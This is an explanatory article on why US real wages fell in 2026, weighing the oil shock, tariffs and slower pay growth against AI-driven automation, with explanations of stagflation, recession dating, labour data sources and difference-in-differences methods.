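# Stagflation, recession or AI as the cause of falling wages, and when AI's effects on work appear in the data

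## What do falling wages, stagflation and recession mean?

In 2026 wages in the United States are rising more slowly than prices, employers are hiring few people, and artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading quickly through workplaces. Economists disagree about how these facts are connected. Inflation and weak hiring can reduce what wages buy and keep young people out of jobs, even without new technology. AI can also reduce demand for some work, and it may affect people early in their careers first. Both may be happening at once, and the question would then be how much each contributes.

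### Nominal and real wages

A nominal wage is pay in money terms. A real wage is pay adjusted for consumer prices, so it measures what the pay can buy. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and spends all of it. Over a year, her pay rises 3% to $1,030, but the cost of the same purchases rises 4% to $1,040. She can no longer afford everything she bought last year, because her real wage has fallen by about 1% (1.03 divided by 1.04 is about 0.990). When the changes are small, subtracting the price rise from the pay rise gives nearly the same answer.

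Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. If it falls from 4% to 2%, prices still rise, but more slowly, and the worker regains the purchasing power she lost only when her pay rises faster than prices.

The usual official measure of real pay comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026), which divides average hourly pay at private employers by the consumer price index. It fell 0.5% in the year to September 2026. The Bureau does not adjust the average for changes in workers' occupations, ages or schooling, so it can mislead. A café with two baristas on $15 an hour and a manager on $30 pays $20 on average. If the owner lets one barista go, the average rises to $22.50, though nobody has had a raise. A freeze on hiring young people, who mostly earn less than their colleagues, likewise pushes the average wage up.

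### Recession and stagflation

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the quasi-official dates of US recessions. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A committee judges depth, spread and duration together, and an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. The committee counted the slump of early 2020, which lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread. It looks at several monthly series, including payroll employment, household income without government transfers, consumer spending and industrial production. It does not use the common newspaper rule that two consecutive quarters of falling output make a recession, a test the 2001 recession would have failed.

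The committee deliberately waits for the statistics to settle. Since 1980 it has announced the start of a recession four to twelve months after it began, so a recession can be well under way before the committee officially dates it.

Recession also refers to the direction of economic activity, not its level, so a recession ends once activity stops shrinking, even if conditions are still poor. The unemployment rate kept rising for 15 months after the recession that ended in March 1991. After the recession that ended in June 2009, payroll employment took until May 2014 to pass its earlier peak. Graduates can therefore face a dismal job market while the economy is expanding by the NBER's definition.

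Stagflation is high inflation together with stagnant output and weak employment. The Cleveland Fed's *Infographic on Inflation* (2025) calls the combination unusual, since inflation typically picks up when growth is strong. Prices and hiring rise together in a boom, when customers want more than firms can readily produce, and both ease in a slump. Prices and unemployment normally rise together only when something damages the economy's supply side, for instance by making a crucial product scarce or expensive.

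In the 1970s that product was oil. Arab producers stopped selling to the United States in October 1973 and cut output. The price rose from $2.90 a barrel to $11.65 by January 1974, according to Corbett's *Oil Shock of 1973-74*. More expensive oil raises the cost of making and moving almost everything, so firms charge more. It also leaves households with less to spend on other things, so sales weaken and firms hire fewer people. In the mid-1970s, inflation exceeded 12% and unemployment peaked at 9%, according to the Cleveland Fed. A second crisis followed the Iranian revolution of 1979 and tripled the price of oil.

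The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had no good response to stagflation, because lower interest rates would have raised both employment and inflation, and higher rates would have lowered both. From 1979 its chairman, Paul Volcker, chose to fight inflation. Bryan writes in *The Great Inflation* that this pushed unemployment to nearly 11% before the recession of 1981–82 ended, by which time inflation was below 5%.

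Some economists doubt that oil was the main cause of the 1970s stagflation. Kilian, in *Lessons from the destabilization of inflation in the 1970s*, notes that US inflation was already above 7% before the first oil crisis began. He blames the Federal Reserve, which had let the money supply expand rapidly from 1971. In the models he favours, such an expansion produces a boom and then, about three years later, rising inflation and falling output, even if the oil supply does not change. He argues that the boom was worldwide and drove up the price of oil along with the prices of scrap metal and other raw materials. Bryan also traces the long inflation to the Federal Reserve's policies, but gives the energy crises a larger part in making it worse. The timing supports Kilian's account of how the inflation began, but it does not show that the oil shocks were harmless. "Stagflation" describes a set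 of symptoms, and economists still disagree about their cause fifty years later.

Falling real wages are distinct from both stagflation and recession. Real wages can fall while output and employment grow if prices rise faster than employers raise pay. They can also rise in a recession for people who keep their jobs, if inflation falls sharply.

### Cyclical and structural effects

A cyclical effect on jobs or pay comes from a temporary swing in spending, interest rates or costs, and fades when the swing ends. For example, a hotel that lays off cleaners in a slump will need cleaners again when guests return. A structural effect is a lasting change in which workers employers want and what work they want done. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, gives the example of aerospace engineers who were as skilled as before but lost their jobs when the US space programme shrank and demand shifted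 to other skills.

The economists Erica Groshen and Simon Potter distinguished temporary layoffs from permanent ones, according to a summary in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In a temporary layoff, the employer suspends the job and the worker expects to be called back. In a permanent layoff, the job is gone and the worker has to find a different one, which takes longer. They argued that most layoffs in the 2001 recession were permanent, and that this was why employment recovered so slowly after a mild downturn.

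Their case also shows how the two kinds of effect can combine. A firm may have known for years that it could manage with fewer clerks, but cut jobs only when sales fall. The job losses then come during the downturn, but whether the jobs return depends on the technology. When a firm freezes hiring, an outsider can't tell at the time which kind of effect is behind it.

Diamond (2013), in *Cyclical Unemployment, Structural Unemployment*, observes that whenever unemployment stays high for long, analysts start disputing how much of it is structural. The answer matters for policy. *Employment Growth* (2009), an article in the Chicago Fed's journal, notes that some unemployment may come from workers moving from shrinking industries to growing ones, so a high rate can make the economy look weaker, and the room for lower interest rates look larger, than they are. Lisa Cook (2026), a Federal Reserve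 governor, applied this point to AI in a February speech. She said that if AI raises productivity and unemployment together, the unemployment may not indicate slack, meaning idle capacity that extra spending could put back to work. Cutting interest rates might then add to inflation without fixing the unemployment.

### Generative AI and exposure to it

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the most familiar examples. Researchers usually date its arrival from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was the first such product to be widely used by the general public. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford study of payroll records behind much of the current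 debate, compares employment in each group with its level in that month.

The launch date is convenient but inexact. It marks when people could start using the tool, but firms took months or years to build it into their work. The systems of late 2022 could also do far less than those of 2026. Any effect of AI on jobs might therefore start small and grow, with no visible break at the launch.

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it.

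### Where the numbers come from

Most of the American evidence comes from four sources. A study of young workers in jobs exposed to AI would ideally use data that are released quickly and that record each worker's age and occupation for a large number of workers. None of the four sources provides all of this for the whole economy.

| Source | What it draws on | Worker's age | Occupation | Delay |
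|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | About 60,000 households | Yes | Yes | Weeks |
| Employer payroll survey | About 119,000 businesses and government agencies | No | No, industry only | Weeks |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Employers' unemployment insurance records | Yes | No, industry only | About three quarters |
| ADP sample | Payrolls of 3.5 to 5 million workers | Yes | Yes, with gaps | About two months |

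The unemployment rate comes from the CPS, which surveys people aged 16 and over about their work and job search. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* defines people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, could have started a job, and had actively looked for one in the past four weeks, though workers awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked. A graduate who gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed. The survey's weakness is its small sample. According to the Bureau's *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, a monthly change in total employment must be about 600,000 people for the CPS to detect it reliably. Programmers aged 22 to 25 make up so little of the sample that a handful of households entering or leaving it can change the result substantially.

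The payroll survey, formally the Current Employment Statistics survey, covers about 26% of all nonfarm payroll jobs and can detect a monthly change of roughly 122,000 jobs. It provides the monthly jobs figure and the average hourly pay used to calculate real wages. It counts jobs, so someone with two employers appears twice, and it leaves out farm workers and the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each month's figure twice and then, once a year, resets the series to match tax records covering nearly all employers. Over ten years the annual correction averaged 0.2% of employment, up or down. That is about 300,000 jobs, which is a lot when monthly growth is slow. The GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, warned in June that falling response rates put the quality of both surveys at risk.

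QWI avoids the sampling problem because it comes from the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)*. It counts hires separately from separations (all departures from jobs, including layoffs, resignations and retirements), so researchers can tell whether a group is shrinking because more people are leaving or because firms have stopped hiring. The Census Bureau breaks the data down by industry, place, firm size and workers' age, sex or education, but not by occupation, so an accountant and a nurse at the same hospital both appear as hospital employees. Tucker, in *You're (not) Hired* (2026), works around this by giving an exposure score to each combination of industry and state, then following workers aged 22 to 24 within it, though this measures exposure less precisely. The data also arrive late, with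 the newest quarter in the Census Bureau's *National QWI (NQWI) Data* typically three quarters old on release.

ADP is a private company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its records for full-time workers under 70 at firms present in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Because these records show age, pay and job title, this sample comes closest of the four to what is needed to answer the question. But it covers only ADP's customers, and it leans towards larger firms, manufacturing and wholesale trade, and exposed occupations. About 30% of job titles are missing, and the researchers fill in what they can from the same worker's other months. Requiring firms to be present throughout also leaves out start-ups and firms that failed.

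### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Total employment can't show what AI has done, because interest rates, prices and the general state of business move it as well. Most studies therefore set the change in exposed jobs beside the change in other jobs over the same period. Here is an invented case for young workers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 102 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 110 |

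Exposed jobs grew by 2%, from 100 to 102, while other jobs grew by 10%, a gap of eight percentage points. If exposed jobs had kept pace, there would be 110 of them, so they are about 7% short. This is a relative decline, and a headline could truthfully report that young workers in exposed jobs had fallen 7% behind. It would be an absolute decline only if the number of exposed jobs had fallen below 100. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state their main result as a relative decline, so it has to be read alongside the separate change in each group.

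The method cancels out whatever affects both groups equally. If a recession took 5% off each, the relative gap would stay the same. Attributing a change in the gap to AI assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without it. Researchers check this assumption by looking at the years before ChatGPT. If exposed jobs were already falling behind (a "pre-trend"), AI can't be the only cause.

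A further check uses older workers. Suppose that among them exposed jobs grew by 5% and other jobs by 7%, a gap of two points. This gap may reflect something slowing exposed occupations in general, such as weak demand for what they produce. Subtracting it from the younger workers' gap leaves six points specific to the young. Economists call this a triple difference. It removes anything that affects an exposed occupation equally at all ages, including any effect of AI that is the same across ages.

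Even a sound comparison does not measure how many jobs were lost. Suppose both groups of young workers would have grown to 106 without AI, but AI led four people to take other jobs instead of exposed ones. The groups would then number 102 and 110, as in the table, but the total number of people at work would still be 212.

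## How would an AI shock look different from a downturn or an oil shock?

A downturn, a jump in oil prices and a wave of automation can all put people out of work. A downturn starts when customers spend less, an oil shock when firms' costs rise, and automation when firms can produce the same amount with fewer people. Prices, output and pay should therefore respond differently in each case. The effect of automation on jobs is the hardest to predict, because the technology can create work as well as remove it.

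### What automation does to the demand for workers

Economists often analyse automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk enters invoices, chases late payers, reconciles the books and answers colleagues' questions. If software enters the invoices, the clerk still has a job, but the firm needs fewer hours of clerks' time. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). It reduces the demand for labour and the labour share, which is the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits. The labour share falls because money that used to go to clerks now goes to the software's owners.

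Automation also makes production cheaper. The firm can cut its price and sell more, or its customers can spend what they save on other things, and both create more work in the tasks that people still do. This productivity effect is larger when the technology saves more money. Software that is only slightly cheaper than a clerk can take over as many tasks as software that costs almost nothing, but it can be worse for workers because it frees little money to create demand elsewhere.

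New tasks also create demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their framework new tasks always raise both labour demand and the labour share. Cook noted in her February speech that 60% of today's occupations did not exist in 1940, citing cybersecurity analyst as one example.

The gains may not offset the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. New occupations may also take years to form, whereas a firm can stop giving a task to people soon after the software works. Cook warned that job losses may come before job creation and raise unemployment in the meantime.

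### When cheaper output adds jobs

Whether an industry loses jobs when it automates depends heavily on how much more its customers buy when the price falls. Economists usually measure this with the price elasticity of demand. A 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if it is 1.5.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, builds a simple model on this. Let output per worker rise by a factor A while the wage stays the same. The labour cost of each unit falls to 1/A of its old level, and competition forces the price down with it. Sales then grow by a factor of A to the power of the elasticity. But each worker now produces A times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

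A^elasticity ÷ A = A^(elasticity − 1)

Take A = 1.25, so that each worker produces 25% more and the price falls by 20%:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The same technology removes about a ninth of the jobs in one market and adds about an eighth in another. The result also depends on competition. Suppose a firm with few rivals cuts its price by only 10% and keeps the rest of the saving as profit. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, it sells 17% more, and jobs fall by about 6%.

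Bessen uses the model to explain why American textile, steel and car makers hired for decades while their productivity rose quickly, and then shed workers. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let people buy more clothes and eventually curtains. Once they had most of the cloth they wanted, they bought little more when the price fell further. By Bessen's rough estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

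These industries still needed people for part of the work. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, that largely disappeared because of automation. Writing before ChatGPT, he expected partial automation to remain the rule for another ten or twenty years. If AI can do the whole of a job, extra sales create no work for people in that job, however elastic demand is. So the economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, looks at the number of tasks in a job as well as the elasticity of demand. He thinks people worry too little about trucking and warehousing.

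Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, apply the argument to programmers. A coding assistant lets each programmer finish work sooner, so firms need fewer programmers if customers want little more software. They may need more if cheap software opens up a much larger market. Crane and Soto think this expansion is more likely in the long run, since businesses need time to develop new products. So an exposure score can't predict whether an occupation will grow or shrink, and growth in an exposed occupation doesn't prove that AI has had no effect on it.

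### The expected signs

The table below gives the expected effect of each shock if it came alone. "Labour-saving AI" means AI that displaces more work in exposed jobs than it creates there. Its effects may take years to develop, while those of a downturn or an oil shock can appear within months.

| | Fall in spending | Oil or tariff shock | Labour-saving AI | Overlap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
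| Inflation | Down | Up | Down | Fall in spending |
| Output | Down | Down | Up | None |
| Productivity | Down at first | Down | Up | None at first |
| Unemployment | Up | Up | Up, at least for a time | Both |
| Vacancies | Down almost everywhere | Down almost everywhere | Down in exposed jobs, steady or up elsewhere | Both, within exposed jobs |
| Labour share | Often up at first | Unclear | Down | Possible with oil or tariffs |
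| Hiring and layoffs | Hiring falls, layoffs jump | Hiring falls, layoffs rise | Hiring falls in exposed jobs, layoffs may stay low | Both, on hiring |
| Pay in exposed jobs compared with others | Little change | Little change | Down | None, in principle |

In a downturn, people spend less, so sellers compete for fewer customers and hold their prices down. Higher oil prices raise firms' costs, and firms pass some of the increase on to customers. Labour-saving AI lowers the cost of producing each unit, so it should pull inflation down. Low inflation and rising unemployment would fit either AI or an ordinary downturn. High inflation is harder to explain by labour-saving AI alone.

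Output and productivity (output per hour worked) distinguish the explanations better. In a downturn, sales usually fall faster than payrolls because firms keep trained staff they hope to need again, so productivity falls. This can reverse once layoffs catch up. Expensive energy also reduces what firms can profitably make with the workers and machines they have. AI, however, should let the economy produce more even as some people lose work.

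Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, applied this kind of reasoning to American data from 1983 to 2018. They compared automation with three other lasting changes: weaker bargaining power among workers, greater market power among firms, and cheaper investment goods. In their model, only automation raises output while lowering wages and hours worked. Weaker bargaining power lowers wages but raises hours, since labour becomes cheaper to hire. They required these signs to hold only at 16 quarters after a shock, because the short-run effects are less reliable; in some versions of the model, automation reduces output at first. Sixteen quarters after the launch of ChatGPT is November 2026, and many firms started using AI well after the launch.

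Unemployment rises under all three shocks, so a higher rate doesn't show which one caused it. Vacancies are more useful, and economists have used them to settle a similar argument. David Lilien had noticed that American unemployment was high when some industries were growing much faster than others. He inferred that workers moving between industries accounted for much of the rise in unemployment during recessions. Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, replied that an ordinary slump would produce the same pattern, because some industries always suffer more than others. They tested this using job advertisements. If demand were only shifting between industries, the growing ones should have been advertising for staff. Instead, advertising fell when industries' growth rates diverged, which suggested that demand was weak overall.

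Reallocation can still matter for some of the unemployed. In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, Brainard and Cutler measured reallocation by how much stock market returns differed between industries. They attributed about 40% of unemployment to it on average, and a larger share of long spells, though cyclical shocks explained more of the rises and falls in unemployment over time. The vacancy test works for AI only if demand grows elsewhere. An AI that could do most kinds of office work might reduce vacancies across much of the economy, as a downturn does.

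The task account predicts a falling labour share, but other things can cause one too. Bergholt and colleagues find that the share also falls when firms gain market power and can raise prices further above their costs. They attribute most of its movement between 1983 and 2018 to automation, with market power becoming more important after the recession of 2007–09. They caution that their method would count as automation any omitted force that moved their variables in the same directions. In a downturn the labour share often rises at first, because profits shrink faster than payrolls. After an oil shock it could rise or fall, depending on whether wages or profits absorb more of the cost.

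Layoffs help distinguish a deep recession from gradual automation. A company whose sales have collapsed may have to cut its wage bill within weeks, while one that is bringing in new software can wait for people to leave and not replace them. This hurts people looking for a first job but barely shows up in layoff figures. Firms also freeze hiring in a mild slowdown, however, so weak hiring with few layoffs is consistent with AI but not much evidence for it.

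The remaining comparison is between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. Crane and Soto assume that a shock to an industry scales all its jobs up or down together, while an AI shock changes the mix of jobs. For example, a software company might have 60 programmers and 40 other staff. If sales fall by 10% and the company cuts all staff in proportion, it has 54 programmers and 36 others, so programmers are still 60% of the workforce. If AI lets it manage with 50 programmers and it keeps the other 40 staff, the programmers' share falls to about 56%. This is a strong assumption, because a firm short of money may first cut the staff who work on future products.

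Pay should follow a similar pattern, falling in exposed jobs relative to others, though Imas points out that automating one task can also raise pay in a job by making the remaining tasks more valuable. An oil shock reduces real wages across the economy by raising prices faster than pay. Labour-saving AI would hold prices down, so it would reduce real wages only if it weakened pay so much that pay still fell behind prices.

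### Where the clean pattern breaks down

Tariffs fit their column less well than oil does. Barnichon and Singh (2025), in *What Is a Tariff Shock?*, studied 150 years of American tariff changes and found that increases raised unemployment but lowered inflation, as a fall in spending would. Their results were similar for the period after the Second World War, and for France and Britain. In a shorter paper, *What Can History Tell Us About Tariff Shocks?*, they suggest that large tariff changes make people uncertain and therefore reluctant to spend. Two other economists at the San Francisco Fed studied 40 years of international data, according to Fox Business' *Tariffs have surprising effect on unemployment and inflation patterns, Fed analysis reveals*, and found that inflation fell and unemployment rose at first, but that inflation later increased while unemployment returned to normal. A tariff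 can therefore look like a downturn at first and more like an oil shock a few years later.

AI can also raise inflation at first, because firms spend more on chips, data centres and electricity before it saves any labour. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) state in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* that, in general, AI raises inflation if demand grows ahead of supply and lowers it if demand trails behind.

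Whether AI first lowers or raises inflation depends partly on expectations. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), a Bank for International Settlements study, models AI as a permanent rise in productivity. If households and firms do not expect the gains, inflation falls at first, and moderate inflation follows as incomes grow. If they expect the gains, they spend and invest in advance, and inflation rises immediately. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, made a similar point in his May 2026 speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. He compared the AI boom to a "news shock", in which the promise of future supply raises demand today.

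Productivity may also be slow to respond. Musalem notes that firms must spend on training, software and new ways of working before they benefit from AI, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. During this investment phase, AI would push up both prices and output, as an ordinary boom does. It could even reduce real wages by making electricity and other goods more expensive, before it replaced any workers. Price data are needed to tell whether this is happening in 2026.

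Shocks can also arrive together and hide one another. In the invented case below, a supply shock and labour-saving AI hit in the same year:

| | Supply shock | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | +1% | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| Output | −1% | +1% | 0 |
| Employment | −1% | −1% | −2% |
| Output per worker | 0 | +2% | +2% |

Prices have risen, output has stalled and employment has dropped. An economist who looked only at those figures would diagnose mild stagflation and miss AI's part in it. The rise in output per worker points to AI here, but a downturn that lowered productivity at the same time would have masked that rise. The causes may also be linked, since a recession can prompt firms to automate sooner than planned.

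### Why the diagnosis matters for policy

AI's effect on jobs also depends on how far and how fast it develops. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a February speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, sets out three scenarios. In the first, firms adopt AI a little faster than they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies, and productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s. Some occupations disappear and unemployment may rise for a while, but many workers retrain or find other jobs, and real wages go up.

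Barr calls the rapid scenario a "jobless boom". In it, AI replaces many professional and service workers, while robots and driverless vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. Layoffs soar, and over time many people leave the labour force because employers have no use for them. Output still grows strongly. The scenario is an extreme version of the table's AI column, except that the table shows layoffs staying low.

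In Barr's remaining scenario, AI progress stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or capital. He cites an estimate that AI investment will need $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If too few customers appear, lenders could suffer as they did after companies overbuilt railways in the nineteenth century and fibre-optic cable around 2000. AI would then have caused a downturn, but people would lose their jobs because investment had collapsed, not because AI had replaced them. In the data, this would look like a fall in spending.

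In February Barr thought the research so far fitted gradual adoption best, though he did not rule out more extreme outcomes. Whether job losses come from AI or a downturn matters to him because the Federal Reserve's main tool works on spending. Lower interest rates make it cheaper to borrow for a house, a car or a new factory. Firms then sell more and hire again, so the policy suits a cyclical fall in jobs. But if software now processes a company's invoices, it can also process the extra invoices that come with higher sales, so the company doesn't need to rehire its clerks. Cheaper borrowing might create other jobs that some of the clerks could take, but it can't restore demand for clerks to do the automated task. Barr said that monetary policy cannot address the structural factors behind long-run employment.

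He added that officials may struggle to tell the two kinds of change apart at the time, and that some parts of the labour market may be changing structurally while others are not. If the Federal Reserve mistakes a slump for automation, it may keep rates too high and leave people out of work who could have been rehired. The opposite mistake may lead it to cut rates too far and add to inflation, the risk that Cook described.

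Musalem thinks the Federal Reserve made an error of this second kind in the 1970s, when it overestimated productivity growth and how fast the economy could expand. He contrasts this with the 1990s, when computers did raise productivity. Officials did not raise rates then, even though growth looked too fast, but they did not cut them either. They kept the main rate above 5% while inflation excluding food and energy fell from about 3% towards 2%.

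Barr does not expect the AI boom to justify lower interest rates. Firms want to borrow heavily for AI, and households that expect higher pay may save less. Both push up the interest rate at which the economy is in balance. For workers whose tasks AI has taken over, he and Cook look instead to training, education and help in finding new work. Barr concedes that the historical record of such efforts is "not encouraging".

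## Why are real wages falling in 2026?

Real average hourly earnings in the United States fell 0.7% in the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*. In September alone, they fell 0.5%, as hourly pay rose 0.1% and prices rose 0.6% (*Real Average Hourly Earnings Fall 0.5% in September*, 2026). They were unchanged in October, according to the Bureau's *Real average hourly earnings for all employees were unchanged in October*.

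Pay is still rising more slowly than prices. Hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November 2026, down from 3.1% a month earlier, according to Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*. The latest official annual inflation rate is 3.7%, for September. The Labor Department could not calculate October's rate because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025. Brown (2026), in *Harsh new inflation reality*, estimates October's rate at 4% by assuming that prices in October 2025 were halfway between those of September and November 2025. The gap between pay growth and inflation is therefore about 0.7 to 1 percentage point, though this compares November's pay growth with inflation in September and October.

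Average hourly pay rose from $36.28 to $37.53 in the year to May, while prices rose 4.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay would have had to reach $37.79 an hour to keep up with prices. The average worker was therefore 26 cents an hour short, or about $9 over a 34.3-hour week.

### When pay fell behind prices

Press accounts disagree on how long real wages have been falling. Brown counts three months to October in which inflation matched or beat wage growth. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, interviewed in Marketplace's *Wages aren't keeping up with prices. Consumers feel that pressure* (2026), says about six months. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly series, real hourly pay fell below its year-earlier level in April 2026, for the first time since April 2023.

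| Twelve months to | Hourly pay | Consumer prices | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about +3.6% | +2.4% | +1.2% |
| March | +3.4% | +3.3% | +0.2% |
| April | +3.6% | +3.8% | −0.3% |
| May | +3.4% | +4.2% | −0.8% |
| June | +3.5% | +3.5% | 0.0% |
| September | about +3.0% | +3.7% | −0.7% |

The pay figures for February and September are calculated from the other two columns. The annual change was zero in June, which may be why some counts start later. The Bureau first reported a 0.1% gain for June, and small revisions like this matter when the numbers are so close to zero. In July the annual change was negative again, at −0.2%.

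Weekly pay held up slightly better because the average working week grew longer. In July, real weekly earnings were 0.1% higher than a year before.

### Slower pay or faster inflation?

Real wages can start falling because pay growth slows, inflation rises, or both. AI that displaces workers would lower real wages mainly by slowing pay growth, so it could explain little of any fall that comes from higher inflation.

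The Employment Cost Index, another Bureau series, suits this better than average hourly pay. It follows what employers pay for a fixed mix of jobs, so it largely avoids the café problem. On this measure, wage growth in the private sector slowed from 3.5% in the second quarter of 2025 to 3.1% a year later, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Real wages fell 0.4%, their first fall since 2022. Inflation rose from 2.7% to 3.5% between the two Junes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The subtraction runs:

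- Second quarter of 2025: 3.5 − 2.7 = +0.8
- Second quarter of 2026: 3.1 − 3.5 = −0.4

Real wage growth dropped by 1.2 percentage points. Slower pay growth accounts for 0.4 points of this and faster inflation for 0.8, or two thirds. The next table repeats this calculation for average hourly pay in three different months. The September row uses the 3.0% inflation rate for the year to September 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025).

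| Pay measure | Pay growth, a year earlier and latest | Inflation, a year earlier and latest | Drop in real wage growth | Part due to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, May 2026 | 4.0%, 3.4% | 2.4%, 4.2% | 2.4 points | Three quarters |
| Hourly pay, June 2026 | 3.9%, 3.5% | 2.7%, 3.5% | 1.2 points | Two thirds |
| Employment Cost Index, second quarter | 3.5%, 3.1% | 2.7%, 3.5% | 1.2 points | Two thirds |
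| Hourly pay, September 2026 | 3.8%, 3.0% | 3.0%, 3.7% | 1.5 points | About half |

The two measures nearly match for June, which suggests that the slowdown in pay is real and not the result of a changing mix of workers.

Inflation's share shrank between May and September because inflation had already picked up by September 2025, which made the increase over the year smaller, and because pay growth slowed further. In May, the rise in inflation was enough by itself to push real wages down, since even the previous year's pay growth of 4.0% would have fallen short of 4.2% inflation. By September, neither the rise in inflation nor the slowdown in pay growth would have lowered real wages by itself. The previous year's pay growth of 3.8% would have just covered inflation of 3.7%, and pay growth of 3.0% would have matched the previous year's inflation of 3.0%.

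In *Digging Into The Recent Wage Decline*, the economist Jared Bernstein measured the change in real wages from February instead of from a year earlier, and found a much larger role for inflation. He followed production and nonsupervisory workers, the roughly 80% of employees on middle and lower wages. Their pay outgrew prices by 1.3% between January 2025 and February 2026, but they lost almost all of that gain in the next three months. At annual rates, real wages went from growing 1.2% to shrinking 4.5%, while inflation rose from 2.4% to 7.9%. Higher inflation therefore accounts for about 5.5 points of the 5.7-point drop in real wage growth.

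His result fits with the table. Pay growth has been slowing gradually for a long time, so the slowdown is small over three months but adds up over a year, whereas inflation jumped. The jump in prices explains almost all of the drop in real wages in the spring of 2026, but slower pay growth matters more in explaining why workers had no cushion against it.

Broader measures also fell. *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3* (Chinn, 2026) reports that inflation-adjusted median weekly earnings fell in the third quarter. *It's not a recession* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman Sachs economists Manuel Abecasis and Joseph Briggs that real personal income per worker, excluding government transfers, had fallen 0.6% over the year. They described a fall of that size as "rarely seen outside of recession". The two exceptions they found were in 2013, after companies had paid dividends early in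 2012 to avoid a tax rise, and during the inflation surge of mid-2022.

Personal income includes wages and other income, such as dividends and farmers' profits. Goldman thought that temporary swings in farm income and a Social Security payout the year before had exaggerated the fall, and it expected those distortions to fade. It attributed the rest of the fall to wages not keeping up as tariffs raised the cost of goods and energy became more expensive.

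### Oil and tariffs

Before the Iran war, inflation was low by recent standards, at 2.4% in the year to February, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Prices then rose 0.9% in March, 0.6% in April and 0.5% in May, as the war disrupted oil supplies. They fell 0.4% in June. Petrol prices rose 9.1% in September and accounted for more than half of that month's overall price rise, according to CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026).

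June's data help separate the effect of prices on real wages from the effect of AI. Nominal hourly pay rose 0.3% that month, the same as in May, but prices fell, so real hourly pay rose 0.8%, more than workers often gain in a year. A loss of bargaining power to AI would be unlikely to reverse in June and return by September, while oil prices often fall and rise again that quickly.

The size of the oil shock can be roughly estimated by comparing overall inflation with core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Brown puts core inflation at 2.6% in the year to September, compared with 3.7% for all prices. Food and energy therefore added 1.1 percentage points to inflation by rising faster than other prices. If they had risen only as fast as other prices, pay growth of about 3.0% would have produced a real gain of 0.4% instead of a loss of 0.7%.

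This is only an approximation. It leaves out fuel costs that reach consumers through other goods and services, as when a haulier charges a furniture shop more for deliveries. PBS News' *Inflation worsened last month to 3.7% as midterm elections near* (2026) lists air fares, which depend heavily on fuel, among September's increases. The approximation also counts food price rises unrelated to the war, although Brown reports concern that expensive diesel is now raising food prices.

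New jobs in the oil industry have offset hardly any of the country's losses from high oil prices. Baker finds that oil and gas extraction lost 2,600 jobs over the year to November, while the firms that support it gained 3,000. He infers that companies don't expect high prices to last, so they see no point in expanding. Meanwhile, high prices benefit the companies' owners but few workers.

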